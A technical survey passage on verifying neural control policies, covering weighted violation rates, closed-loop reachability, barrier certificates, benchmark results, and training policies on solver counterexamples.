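As with sensor noise, one can weight each piece of the input region by its probability instead of its volume. If vᵢ is the share of piece i that violates the property and wᵢ is the share of the policy's observations that fall in that piece, the sum

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

estimates how often the policy makes a forbidden choice, provided that observations are spread evenly within each piece. The ordinary violation rate is the special case in which wᵢ is the piece's share of the volume. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues allows for both, since it lists the size and the probability of unsafe regions as ways to assess the remaining risk.

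The weights have to come from running the policy in its environment. They apply only to that policy, because its actions help determine which states it reaches next. Retraining may change both the unsafe regions and the weights.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) check the states along a robot's own path, so they don't need to estimate weights. At each state, they compute guaranteed bounds on the robot's speed and rate of turn when every input may be wrong by up to 0.01. They then simulate nine combinations of speed and turn rate from within these bounds for one control step. The state counts as safe if none of the nine brings the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. Because this checks only a sample of the combinations within the bounds, it does not prove that the state is safe.

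They applied this measure to seven training methods and counted collisions. The correlation between the share of unsafe states and the collision rate is about 0.74. The method with the lowest share of unsafe states, 0.9 per cent, also had the lowest collision rate, 1.7 per cent. But plain TD3, trained without a safety constraint, had the second-lowest share of unsafe states, 1.6 per cent, and collided in 15 per cent of its runs. For every method, runs that ended in a collision contained more unsafe states than successful runs did. This is partly unavoidable because a robot must come close to an obstacle to collide with it. Even in the collision runs, at least 84 per cent of the states counted as safe, so a policy can look safe when averaged over states even if a few of those states determine whether it collides.

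The best policy then drove a physical robot in 500 trials. Its collision rate rose from 1.7 per cent in simulation to 8.0 per cent, while the share of safe states barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 per cent. He and colleagues take the stable share as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins, but the measure also did not reflect a nearly fivefold increase in collisions. They attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in the robot's response, and a check of one idealised step at a time could easily miss the effect of such delays. The check also takes about 2.5 seconds per state and nearly four minutes per run, and its bounds require a small network.

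A more basic problem with weighting by visited states is that it hides violations in states the policy does not currently visit. Suppose the braking policy normally receives readings spread evenly over the half of the box where x₁ is below 0.5. Its weighted rate is zero. If a faulty sensor then adds 0.3 to every x₁, the readings lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and the policy accelerates wrongly on 22.5 per cent of them. The unweighted rate of 31.25 per cent does show that unsafe inputs exist. Similarly, weights based on the grid agents' 120,000 test actions would have been zero for every violation, yet changing the starting states was enough to produce collisions.

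Weighting the violation rate by visited states better predicts failures under conditions like those of the test, while weighting it by volume also counts unsafe inputs that the policy would meet only if conditions changed. Reporting both rates would distinguish a policy that is safe because it has few unsafe inputs from one that has only avoided them so far.

Someone who can simulate the environment may not need a violation rate. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) shows with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of meeting a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety constraint is at most 1 per cent. A simple version of such a test needs 459 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure. The result does not depend on exposure or consequence, because each test covers the policy's actual behaviour in its environment.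 However, the simulator and the choice of scenarios must match reality well, and, like random sampling of inputs, the test needs a very large number of samples when failures are rare.

### Rates from a verifier that are not proofs

Using a verifier to produce a percentage does not make that percentage a proof. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, 2024) describes using Marabou to test a parking policy. The policy reads 61 laser distances and some signals from the car, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. It parks successfully in 96 per cent of attempts in a driving simulator.

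They took three critical moments from successful parking manoeuvres and wrote two forbidden outputs for each, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn. Without noise, Marabou returned UNSAT for all six. They then added random noise to the laser readings and counted how many of 1,000 queries per test returned SAT. In one test, the share of SAT results reached 11 per cent.

Each query appears to concern a single noisy input, since Bellotti and colleagues leave the verification of input ranges to future work. If so, the solver has no region to search, and it gives the same answer as running the network once. The percentages are then sampling estimates. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true value behind the 11 per cent between about 6 and 16 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. An UNSAT share of 89 per cent does not prove that 89 per cent of a region is free of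 violations. Even the noise-free results cover only three exact inputs. To prove that the policy tolerates small errors, one would give Marabou a range for each laser distance and check all combinations in a single query.

These sampling estimates weight inputs by a model of sensor noise, which may match the inputs the car encounters better than the uniform distribution used for a violation rate. They do not show how often a forbidden output leads to a collision, because Bellotti and colleagues chose the forbidden ranges by trial in the simulator and did not report what happened after each noisy decision.

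These results have the same problem of agents looking safe because they barely move. In most of the tests, forbidden outputs became more common as the noise increased, then less common because the car stayed still more often. Bellotti and colleagues argue that a stationary car can safely hand control back to the driver, and that the policy learned to move only when it is safe. But strong Gaussian noise pushes the readings outside the range the network saw in training, so standing still may just be its response to unfamiliar inputs. The paper's charts show stationary cars separately from moving ones, so readers can see how much of the apparent safety comes from not parking at all.

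## From single decisions to whole trajectories

If an agent errs in 0.1 per cent of its decisions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real errors are rarely independent. As few as 0.1 per cent of runs would contain an error if the errors all fell in the same runs, while every run would contain one if they were spread evenly. The error rate of single decisions does not determine which case is closer to the truth.

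Errors also change what the agent observes next. Suppose each decision pushes a robot up to 1 centimetre off its planned path. If the policy corrects 5 per cent of the existing deviation at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 20 centimetres. If the existing deviation grows by 5 per cent per step, the total can reach 26 metres after 100 steps. The error bound for a single decision is 1 centimetre in both cases.

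Policies that imitate an expert have a related problem, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in 2010. Suppose such a policy errs in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Its first mistake may lead to states the expert never visited, where the policy may err at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can therefore grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε.

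A guarantee for a whole run has to cover the closed loop, meaning the policy together with its environment. Most verifiers do not do this. Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey lists only three methods that analyze more than one step.

### A cart that fails without a wrong decision

A small system shows what the environment adds. A cart stands on a rail that is highest in the middle and ends 2 metres to either side. Its position x is the distance from the middle in metres, negative on the left. At each step, gravity increases this distance by a fifth, and a motor can push the cart back by at most 0.2 metres. The policy's push is

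π(x) = ReLU(x + 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.2) − 0.2.

This equals x when the cart is within 0.2 metres of the middle. Further out, the motor pushes towards the middle with full force. The next position is

g(x) = 1.2x − π(x).

The cart moves from 0.9 to 0.88, then 0.856, and eventually returns to the middle. If it starts at 1.1, it moves to 1.12, then 1.144, and runs off the rail at step 13. The motor pushes as hard as it can throughout, so none of the 13 decisions is wrong. The cart started too far out for this motor, which we cannot detect by checking properties of the policy alone.

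### Unrolling the loop

The most direct method puts several steps into one SMT query. For k steps, the solver looks for a starting position x₀ and later positions such that

x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁), …, xₖ = g(xₖ₋₁), and |xₖ| > 2.

If the cart may start anywhere within 1.1 metres of the middle, the solver returns UNSAT for every k up to 12 and SAT for k = 13. A SAT answer comes with a complete failing run, which an engineer can replay. An UNSAT answer rules out failure only for the chosen number of steps, so someone who stopped at k = 10 would have missed this failure.

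Each step of a trajectory adds another copy of the policy to the query. A twenty-step query on an ACAS Xu network would contain 6,000 ReLUs instead of 300. The solver also needs the environment's exact equations in a form it can handle. Simplex-based solvers need linear or piecewise linear equations, so anyone using them has to approximate the sines and products in most robot models.

### Propagating reachable sets

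Another approach computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step. Li and colleagues show how to do this with alpha-beta-CROWN. The user combines the policy and the equations of motion into one function, and the verifier returns a box that provably contains all its outputs. Computation grows only linearly with the number of steps, but if a box includes states the system can't reach, that error carries over into the next box.

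Suppose the cart starts within 0.9 metres of the middle. If we bound the drift and the push separately, the drift takes the cart to at most 1.08 metres and the push adds at most 0.2, for a total of 1.28. Repeating the calculation gives 1.74 and then 2.28, which is past the end of the rail. The real cart never goes beyond 0.9 metres. The calculation overshoots because it includes cases where the motor pushes outwards when the cart is far out, which the policy never does.

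Splitting the starting range at −0.2 and 0.2 fixes this. In the right-hand piece the push is always 0.2, so the next position lies between 0.04 and 0.88. The left-hand piece is its mirror image, and the middle piece stays close to zero. With more state variables, the number of pieces grows quickly.

Reachable sets can be computed from an imperfect model. If engineers know only that friction lies within some range, they can enlarge each set to include the states that any friction in that range could produce. Many physical models describe continuous motion, so the tool also has to enclose every state the system could pass through between two decisions.

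### Grouping states with predicates

In 2022 Marcel Vinzent, Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann applied predicate abstraction, a technique from program verification, to neural policies. It sorts states into groups by whether a few chosen statements, called predicates, are true of them. For the cart, the predicates "within 1 metre of the middle" and "on the rail" give three groups: near, far and off the rail. An SMT solver then checks each pair of groups. To find out whether the cart can go from near to far, it looks for an x such that

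|x| ≤ 1 and |g(x)| > 1.

The solver returns UNSAT, so a cart that starts near the middle stays there however long the run is. For the far group, it finds a move that takes the cart off the rail.

If "on the rail" is the only predicate, the cart can move from the safe group to the unsafe one, for example from 1.9 to 2.08. The abstraction then contains a path to failure even for a cart that starts in the middle and never comes near 1.9. Adding a predicate removes this false alarm, but each new predicate can double the number of groups.

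The method needs exact rules for how each action changes the state. Vinzent and his co-workers applied it to planning tasks, where such rules exist. They found it practical only when they used faster tests to avoid many of the SMT calls. With these tests, it could outperform both enumerating individual states and unrolling a fixed number of steps.

### Certificates for runs of any length

Control engineers often prove safety with a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state. The states where V(x) ≤ 0 form the claimed safe set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, check two conditions:

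- Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then x is an allowed state.
- Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(g(x)) ≤ 0.

If both conditions hold, a run that starts in the set never leaves it and never reaches a forbidden state. The proof covers infinitely many steps, although each condition involves at most one step. A function with these properties is a form of barrier function, because no run that starts inside its safe set crosses the boundary.

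For the cart, take V(x) = |x| − 0.9. The first condition holds because the rail extends to 2 metres. For the second, the policy's ReLUs divide the set into three parts:

| Position x | Next position | Range of the next position |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to −0.2 | 1.2x + 0.2 | −0.88 to −0.04 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2x | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.2x − 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.88 |

After one step, V is at most −0.02, so the query "V(x) ≤ 0 and V(g(x)) > 0" is UNSAT. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the certificate is also a small network, and an ordinary verifier can check the whole condition.

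With the larger set |x| ≤ 1.1, the solver returns x = 1.1, from which the cart moves to 1.12. Such a counterexample shows that the certificate is wrong, but not always that the policy is unsafe. If someone claimed that a cart starting between 0.3 and 0.9 stays in that range, the solver would find that it can move from 0.3 to 0.16, which is harmless.

The largest valid set is |x| ≤ 1. At x = 1 the cart stays where it is, so V remains 0 and the condition holds. But Yang and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which cannot express strict inequalities, so their query also counts V(g(x)) = 0 as a violation and would return x = 1. They consider such cases rare and easy to avoid by shrinking the set slightly.

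A Lyapunov function proves that the system also settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

For the cart, V(x) = |x| meets this condition wherever 0 < |x| < 1, so the cart returns to the middle. At the target V cannot fall, and very close to it the decrease is too small for numerical bounds to confirm. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance for this in their simplified example. A benchmark in the 2026 VNN-COMP competition instead covers rings of states where V lies between two positive limits, which leaves out the target.

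Both kinds of certificate require a model of one step that is valid throughout the claimed set. Someone must also find V, which can be another neural network. For certificates with ReLUs, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) found that listing the network's linear pieces took far longer than checking the conditions on them. Language models can propose certificates too, since a certificate's source does not matter once it passes a formal check. *LLM2Cert* (2026) tests this on 105 dynamical systems, 25 of them with at least five state variables, and checks the proposals with an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean.

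### How far closed-loop tools reach

The ARCH competition compares tools that verify neural controllers together with the systems they control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows seven tasks and the three tools that attempted most of them:

| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
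|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows down | 6 | 50 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum stays within wide limits | 4 | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot passes an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
| Robot passes an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
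| Quadrotor reaches a set height | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Aeroplane stays level | 12 | 20 | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | violated, 2 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | not attempted | unknown |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Apart from some faster times, the results barely changed from 2025. No tool solved the docking task, although simulations suggest that its controller is safe. The task is hard because the property to verify is a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft, and both the speed and the distance are non-linear functions of the state variables.

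A result listed as "unknown" may still include a proof for part of the starting region. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property for starting ranges one hundredth as wide as required in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume. CORA verified a pole-balancing task only after its developers reduced every starting range to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume. A tick in a table of results therefore means little unless the reader knows which starting region was used.

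The VerticalCAS benchmark uses a collision avoidance system like ACAS Xu, but one that issues climb and descent advisories. The task is to verify whether two aircraft avoid a near miss over ten steps, starting from each of four vertical speeds. The system is safe at two of the four speeds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but at only one if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. These results don't cover every pilot, because a mixture of accelerations could lead to other advisories and a worse outcome.

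The cersyve benchmark uses certificates instead of reachable sets. Yang and colleagues trained and verified one for each of nine control tasks, with two to six state variables. Each certificate is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They also simulated 100 steps from random states to estimate what share of the truly safe states each certificate covers:

| Task | State variables | Time for the final proof | Share of safe states certified |
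|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 172 s | 40% |
| Robot dog avoiding an obstacle | 5 | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm with three joints | 6 | 5.5 s | 40% |

For the robot dog, Yang and colleagues compared their certificate with an earlier, unverified network that had served as a safety filter on the real robot. They found a starting state that the earlier network classified as safe, even though the run from that state violated the safety constraint.

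General-purpose verifiers can now check these certificates. In the 2026 VNN-COMP results that Ladner and colleagues report, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each answered all 12 cersyve queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. On a harder benchmark, which concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80 queries. The other tools each answered at most nine and proved none.

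### Measures that belong to a run

Closed-loop verification can also provide measures for comparing policies, such as the volume of the certified safe set, which ranks them by how many starting states they can handle. A cart whose motor can push it 0.3 metres instead of 0.2 is safe up to 1.5 metres from the middle instead of 1, so its safe set is 50% larger.

The certified volume also depends on the quality of the certificate. If a verifier certified 40 per cent of the stronger cart's safe set and 90 per cent of the weaker cart's, the weaker cart would rank first, with 0.9 metres against 0.6. This error is realistic, because shares as low as 40 per cent occur in cersyve. The certified volume is a lower limit on the true volume, and simulation can give an upper limit. A ranking is secure only if the carts' ranges between these limits do not overlap.

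*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* proposes measuring a policy's quality before deployment by the size of its statistically verified region. Policies from the end of training had larger regions than policies from the first stage, and were more successful in tests on physical hardware. This is direct evidence for the measure, although the later policies may also have improved in other ways.

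The same paper reports regions 6.14 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. These ratios compare volumes, so they exaggerate differences when there are many variables. With the four state variables of the pole and cart, 6.14 times the volume means ranges about 1.57 times as wide. The quadrotor's ranges are also about 1.57 times as wide if its state has 12 variables, as in the ARCH competition.

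A safe set can also show how much sensor error a run tolerates. Suppose the cart's sensor may be wrong by up to δ at every step, and we ask for the largest δ at which the cart still cannot leave the set |x| ≤ 0.9. The worst case is a cart at 0.9 whose sensor reads 0.9 − δ. It stays inside as long as

1.08 − π(0.9 − δ) ≤ 0.9,

which requires a push of at least 0.18 and hence δ ≤ 0.72. Close to the middle, by contrast, any sensor error changes the push, so a radius that demands an unchanged action is zero there. The policy looks fragile decision by decision, yet the run tolerates errors of 72 centimetres because later pushes correct earlier ones.

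Like the robustness radius, these measures can give the top rank to an agent that never moves. A certified lower bound on total reward avoids this. CROP, the framework by Wu, Li and colleagues, computes such a bound by searching through possible runs. It averages the policy's action values over random noise, which limits how far a small perturbation can change them. At each state it can then list every action that a perturbation of size ε could cause. The search follows each action to the next state and repeats this there, and the lowest total reward it finds is the bound.

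Comparing policies over whole trajectories can reverse a ranking based on single decisions. Suppose perturbations can change only one of policy A's ten actions, but that change makes it crash and lowers its reward from 10 to 2. Perturbations can change six of policy B's ten actions, but no combination of those changes lowers its reward below 9. A has the higher action certification rate, 90 per cent against 40, but B has the higher reward bound.

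The search needs a deterministic environment that it can reset. The number of possible runs also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million runs. Wu, Li and colleagues applied CROP to two Atari games, a highway simulation and pole balancing. Later work, including the risk-sensitive bounds described earlier, changes how a run's reward counts.

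Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi avoided the search in 2021. Their agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, and p is the probability that it completes its task under this noise alone. Suppose an adversary also shifts the observations, and the squares of all the shifts in the run add up to at most B². The agent then still succeeds with probability at least

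Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 99 per cent, σ is 0.2 and each shift has length 0.02, the guarantee is 91 per cent for 100 steps but only 63 per cent for 400. Estimating p takes many runs but no equations for the environment. The result ranks policies by how reliably they complete the task, and it applies only to the agent with added noise.

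If the environment is random and its probabilities are known, a certificate can also bound the chance of failure in runs of any length. The certificate is a function V of the state that must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every failure state, and must not increase on average at any step. The probability of ever failing from state x is then at most V(x). For example, suppose a token moves one place up or down with equal probability, stops safely at 0 and fails at 10. Then V(x) = x/10 meets the conditions, and the chance of failure from position 1 is at most 10 per cent.

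Engineers can also measure the margin by which a run meets its requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, which expresses requirements such as "always stay on the rail" or "reach the middle within 30 steps". The logic gives each run a number, also called its robustness, that is positive if the run meets the requirement. For "always stay on the rail", this number is the cart's smallest distance to the end of the rail during the run. A cart that starts at 0.9 scores 1.1 metres. One run's score is not a guarantee for others, but a verifier can bound the lowest score over a whole starting region.

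### What the models leave out

A closed-loop proof holds only for the model of the environment it uses. In cersyve, Yang and colleagues replaced non-linear equations of motion with small neural networks trained to imitate them, so their proofs apply to those networks. If the cart's distance from the middle actually grew by 25 per cent per step instead of 20, a cart at 0.9 would move to 0.925, and the certificate for |x| ≤ 0.9 would be false. The smaller set |x| ≤ 0.5 would remain safe. Engineers who can bound their model's error can treat it as a disturbance and verify a smaller set. Without such a bound, the proof may not apply to the real system.

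The timing of the controller's updates can also affect the result. Three ARCH tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously and found a run that violates the requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difference to this modeling assumption.

A policy with memory enlarges the problem because its memory is part of the system's state. If the cart's policy carried 64 numbers from one step to the next, a certificate would have to cover 65 variables instead of one. The largest cersyve task has six. With several agents, the state must describe all of them, and retraining any one may invalidate the proof. A verifier can instead allow the other agents to do anything within stated limits. The proof then still holds after they are retrained, but the limits may have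 to be so wide that the property becomes false.

An opponent can steer a policy into states it would otherwise never meet. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-workers trained an adversary to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. Its most reliable attack was to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring without KataGo detecting the danger. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

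Tom Tseng and co-workers tested three defences in 2024: training on hand-made positions of this type, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations of the same trap.

Go can be modelled exactly, since its rules are exact and every move in these attacks is legal. A robustness radius around ordinary positions would not cover these attacks, because the adversary reaches unusual positions through a long series of moves instead of slightly altering a familiar one. A proof would have to cover every legal reply at every turn, on a board with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and for a program that combines its network with a search. No closed-loop method described here comes close to that scale.

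## Choosing, training and guarding policies with verification results

Engineers use verification results to decide which policy to deploy, to correct a policy during training and to override it while it runs. Acting on a result can change what they can infer from it. For example, if a team trains a policy until it satisfies ten properties, a proof of those properties is still valid, but it becomes weaker evidence that the policy behaves well in situations they don't cover.

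### Choosing among equally successful policies

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used Marabou to choose among 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. The robot has seven laser sensors, receives the direction and distance of its target, and can move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The researchers trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), taking five snapshots from each of 52 random seeds. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training, so there was little reason to prefer one over another.

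Amir and colleagues checked six properties. Three forbid moving forward into an obstacle when the robot could turn away. The other three forbid turning on the spot forever. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that turns and ends up with the same readings will repeat the same turns endlessly. To find a full circle of 12 turns, the solver has to link 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the angle between sensors, so it shifts the readings by one sensor and adds only one new reading. The solver can therefore connect one observation to the next without a map.

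The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property:

| Forbidden behaviour | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Hitting an obstacle slightly to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Hitting an obstacle slightly to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating left and right turns forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Turning left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
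| Turning right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one property, and the two that passed were both PPO policies. Trials on a physical robot confirmed that policies the solver had flagged did misbehave. The numbers for full circles are minimums because about 29 per cent of those queries reached the 12-hour time limit.

This filter only passes or fails each policy, so it cannot rank the 778 it rejected. The robot trials also do not show that the two policies that passed fail less often in ordinary use. Amir and colleagues caution that PPO's fewer violations mean more robustness in rare cases, not necessarily better performance.

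A policy can also pass all six properties by being overly cautious. Amir and colleagues therefore used bisection to find the shortest distance to an obstacle at which each policy would still move forward. One of the two remaining policies needed twice the distance the other did, so it would tend to take longer paths and might fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

A gradient attack on the same policies found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found. Proofs have a further advantage when a team is choosing among many policies. Suppose all 780 policies violated a property on 1 per cent of its region, and a team tested each on 300 random inputs. Each policy would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no violations, so about 38 would show none, and the team would pick one of those. Choosing the best of many estimates favours policies that were lucky in the test.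 The team could correct for this by testing its choice again on new inputs. An UNSAT answer from a sound verifier needs no such correction, however many policies the team tried.

A verification result applies only to the exact weights that the verifier checked. Amir and colleagues counted 21 cases in which a DDQN policy satisfied a full-circle property at one snapshot but no longer did after further training, compared with 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. Unsafe regions can also move as training continues, so a team has to verify the version it will deploy.

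### Training on a solver's answers

A team can train a policy on its counterexamples instead of rejecting it. *Introspection Learning* (Serrano and Warren, 2019) did this with dReal, an SMT solver that can handle smooth activation functions. dReal's UNSAT answers are reliable, but some of its SAT answers are false alarms, which a team can detect by running the network on the state dReal returns.

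Their main test was Lunar Lander, in which an agent steers a simulated spacecraft onto a landing pad. Training went as follows:

1. The agent learned from its own flights with DDQN, a version of the deep Q-network.
2. Every 100 episodes, the program divided the space outside the landing zone into boxes. For each box, it asked dReal for a state in which the agent would move further away from the pad.
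3. It added each state it found to the agent's store of past experience, as if the agent had crashed there, with a reward of −100.
4. Once the average reward passed a threshold, the queries stopped and training continued as usual.

The agent could therefore learn from mistakes it had not made. Over 20 runs, it solved the task after an average of 893 episodes, while DDQN alone, on average, had not solved it after 500,000 steps.

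Serrano and Warren also used the solver's answers to assess the policy, and called them a robustness measure. At four points in training, they checked again whether the agent would move the wrong way. dReal proved that it would not in 6.3 per cent of cases without the extra training and 24.0 per cent with it. Counterexamples fell from 68.1 to 42.1 per cent, but part of that drop came from timeouts, which rose from 25.6 to 34.0 per cent. Proofs were more common early in training than at the end. Serrano and Warren think this is because the queries stopped partway through and the agent then forgot some of what it had learned.

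### A penalty for nearby violations

Calling a solver throughout training is slow, so *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with random sampling. When a robot enters a state that some property covers, the method draws random inputs from that property's region, runs the policy on them, and subtracts the share of violations from the reward. When the robot does something unsafe, the method also adds a property that forbids the same action in a small area around that state.

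The braking policy shows how this differs from penalising collisions. Suppose a property forbids accelerating when each reading is within 0.2 of its value at (0.7, 0.5). At (0.7, 0.5), the score is 0.4, so the agent brakes and a collision penalty would be zero. But the policy accelerates wherever x₁ is above 0.75, which is 37.5 per cent of that box, so the agent receives a violation penalty of 0.375 before it makes the mistake.

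Sampling gave almost the same average violation rate as verification. For ten partly trained policies and three properties, ProVe computed an average of 76.5 per cent in 2 minutes 37 seconds. Sampling 100 random inputs gave an estimate of 76.0 per cent in 0.05 seconds.

Marchesini and colleagues compared their penalty with plain PPO, with PPO plus a penalty for each collision, and with Lagrangian PPO, which tries to keep the collision cost below a set limit. They then tested the best policies in an arena that none of them had seen. Robots could pass through the obstacles there, so one run could include many collisions:

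| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The violation penalty beat the collision penalty on both measures. The violation rates that ProVe measured in the trained policies, summed over the three properties, were also lower than with the collision penalty, by 8 per cent with fixed obstacles and 30 per cent with moving ones, but they varied so much between training runs that these differences may be due to chance. The results in the new arena are also better evidence than ProVe's because training did not directly target them, whereas the penalty estimates the same quantity that ProVe measures.

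### Training certificates on whole regions

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to train a barrier certificate instead of a policy. It builds on the cersyve method of Yang and colleagues, which searches for errors in the certificate with a gradient attack, trains on them, and calls a complete verifier when the attack finds no more. The attack tends to explore only a small neighbourhood, so it can miss errors elsewhere. The verifier then has to find them, which takes much longer, and the cycle starts again.

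Clement and colleagues replace the attack with a method like RF-ProVe. At regular intervals, this method finds boxes of states where the certificate seems wrong. The program samples states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains on the real errors. When it stops finding errors, a mixed-integer solver checks every state. The solver either proves the certificate, which ends training, or returns another counterexample to train on.

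The table compares the two methods using averages over three random starts. The certified share is again the percentage of truly safe states that the certificate covers.

| Task | Certified share, gradient attack | Certified share, enumeration | Time, gradient attack | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
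| Model racing car | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task, but the averages are uncertain because each comes from three runs. For the robot arm, the standard deviation of the older method's time was larger than the average time. The certified share improved clearly only for the robot arm and the racing car. It fell slightly for the pole on a cart, where the unsafe region has curved edges that are hard to approximate with boxes.

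Using more random states does not fully explain the gain. When Clement and colleagues drew states from the whole space instead of from the boxes, they still obtained a certificate for the pendulum, but not for the robot arm within 5,000 training rounds.

Training the certificate on counterexamples cannot produce a false pass, because the last step is a proof over all states. If the certificate has only memorised the counterexamples, the solver finds an error at another state. Verifying a policy against a list of properties does not give this protection, because the policy may be unsafe in a situation that none of the properties covers.

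### Training to the test

A study of a simulated surgical robot shows how far safety training can fail to carry over to other properties. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a robotic arm to grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it away from a tumour. Eleven properties define the safe workspace by limiting how far the instrument may move in each direction while it approaches the tissue and while it pulls the tissue back. During training, the agent lost reward whenever it left the workspace or touched an organ, and the researchers verified it only afterwards.

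The mean violation rate was 27 per cent for a policy trained without the penalty and 3.07 per cent for one trained with it. Both exposed the tumour about equally well. Despite its low average, the policy trained with the penalty had a serious weakness, a violation rate of 24.4 per cent on the limit that keeps the instrument away from the spine. Its rate was 9.4 per cent on one other property and zero on the remaining nine.

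Pore and colleagues also trained three policies on only some of the properties. They report that each had no violations on the properties used in its training, but their own results include two exceptions, with rates of 14.3 and 1.6 per cent. The following averages come from their figures for individual properties. The last column shows how the policy trained without any safety penalty did on the properties that each of the three policies had not trained on:

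| Properties used in training | Mean rate on those | Mean rate on the others | No safety training, same others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 limits on the approach | 0% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| 2 on the approach, 1 on the pull | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| 5 limits on the pull | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

On properties they were not trained to satisfy, the three policies were not much safer than the one with no safety training. Some violations became far more common. The violation rate for one limit was 11.3 per cent without safety training and 100 per cent in the policy trained on the three limits in the middle row. Pore and colleagues suggest that the agent compensates for a restriction in one direction by moving too far in another, but say this needs further investigation. Chance differences between training runs may also explain some of the changes.

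*Introspection Learning* shows a similar gap. The share of proofs rose from 6.3 to 24.0 per cent on queries taken from those used in training, but only from 83.3 to 85.3 per cent on a different set. The second set left less room for improvement because counterexamples already made up only 1.4 per cent of the answers. They fell to 0.6 per cent.

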